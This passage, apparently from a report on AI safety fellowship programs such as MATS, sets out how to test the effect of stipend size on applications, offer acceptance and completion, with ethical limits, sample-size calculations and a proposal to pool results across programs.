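The experiment shows whether a higher advertised stipend changes the number and kind of people who apply. Because all fellows receive the same pay, any later difference between the two groups comes from who applied rather than from how the money affected them during the program.

It can't show whether people respond to £8,000 because it covers the rent or because it makes the program look serious. It also can't easily show whether the additional applicants would make better fellows. In three cohorts that MATS analyzed, information from applications explained only 8 to 34 percent of the variation in mentors' later ratings.

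It also can't measure the effect on acceptance, because everyone decides on the same offer. To measure that, the organizer has to vary the offers. The program would offer half of the selected applicants at least £6,000 and the other half £8,000. After the deadline, it would raise everyone to £8,000 and make the new offer to those who had refused the lower one. The number who then accept is a direct count of the people the lower stipend would have lost, apart from any who changed their minds for other reasons.

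A lottery can test whether stipends help fellows finish. AI Safety Camp could not pay as many as 78 people who had said a stipend would help. With enough money for half of them, the camp could have chosen recipients by lottery and compared completion rates between the two halves. A lottery is a defensible way to allocate stipends when needs are similar. But with 39 people in each group, the test would reliably detect only a very large effect, such as a rise in completion from 60 to 87 percent.

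#### Ethical and practical limits

Someone who needs £8,000 may never apply if they see £6,000 advertised, and paying fellows more later won't help that person. The lower advertised figure should therefore be no less than the current stipend, so that the experiment doesn't show anyone worse terms than they would otherwise have seen. Writing "at least" before the figure keeps the advertisement truthful if fellows are paid more. Organizers should explain the test to all applicants afterward, and those working with a university will probably need approval from its ethics board.

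Varying the offers is harder to justify, because a person who refuses the lower one might accept another job before the better offer arrives. The program should make the better offer within a few days and hold the places open until then. It also needs the money for the higher rate in advance, which would be an extra £50,000 for 25 fellows.

Applicants also compare notes, and many read several of the same mailing lists, so the form should ask which figure each applicant saw. At MATS, where about a quarter of applicants have applied before, many would already know the usual stipend. A new program, or one about to announce a raise anyway, will get the cleanest result.

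### How many offers a test needs

To compare two acceptance rates, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

offers, where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. For rates of 80 and 90 percent, the calculation is 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.09) / 0.01 = 196, or about 200 offers per group.

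| Rates to tell apart | Offers per group | Total offers | MATS cohorts needed, at 126 offers each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 85% | 902 | 1,804 | 14.3 |
| 80% and 90% | 196 | 392 | 3.1 |
| 80% and 95% | 73 | 146 | 1.2 |

Detecting a difference half as large requires a test more than four times as large. If a raise increases the acceptance rate from 80 to 90 percent, half of the people who would have refused now accept, so most programs should not expect a bigger effect.

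With three cohorts a year, MATS could detect a ten-point rise in its acceptance rate in slightly over a year. A program that makes 30 offers per round would need 13 rounds to detect the same rise. If 24 of the 30 people accept in one round, the program can conclude only that its true acceptance rate is probably between 63 and 90 percent.

#### Pooling several programs

If MATS and three programs that each make 30 offers ran the same test, one round would include 216 offers. That is enough to tell 80 percent from about 93 percent. Two rounds would include 432 offers, enough to detect the ten-point rise.

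Each program would have to assign the two stipends at random among its own offers. The analysis should then compare acceptance rates within each program before averaging the results. Comparing a well-paid program with a badly paid one would confuse the effect of the stipend with the effects of the city, the mentors and the program's reputation. The programs should also agree on the size of the raise, preferably as a percentage, and on the date after which an unanswered offer counts as a refusal.

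The pooled result would be an average and might not apply equally to all the programs. An extra £2,000 probably matters more to a fellow who pays rent than to one in free housing. SPAR is larger than any of these programs, but it could join only if it started offering stipends.

For the basic comparison, programs need to share only four numbers, the offers and acceptances at each rate. They would also need to share applicants' names to identify people with several offers, who may turn down one program just because they prefer another. Sharing names requires consent, which some organizations already request. A commenter on *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* had agreed to let AI safety organizations share their data and received invitations to apply for jobs as a result.
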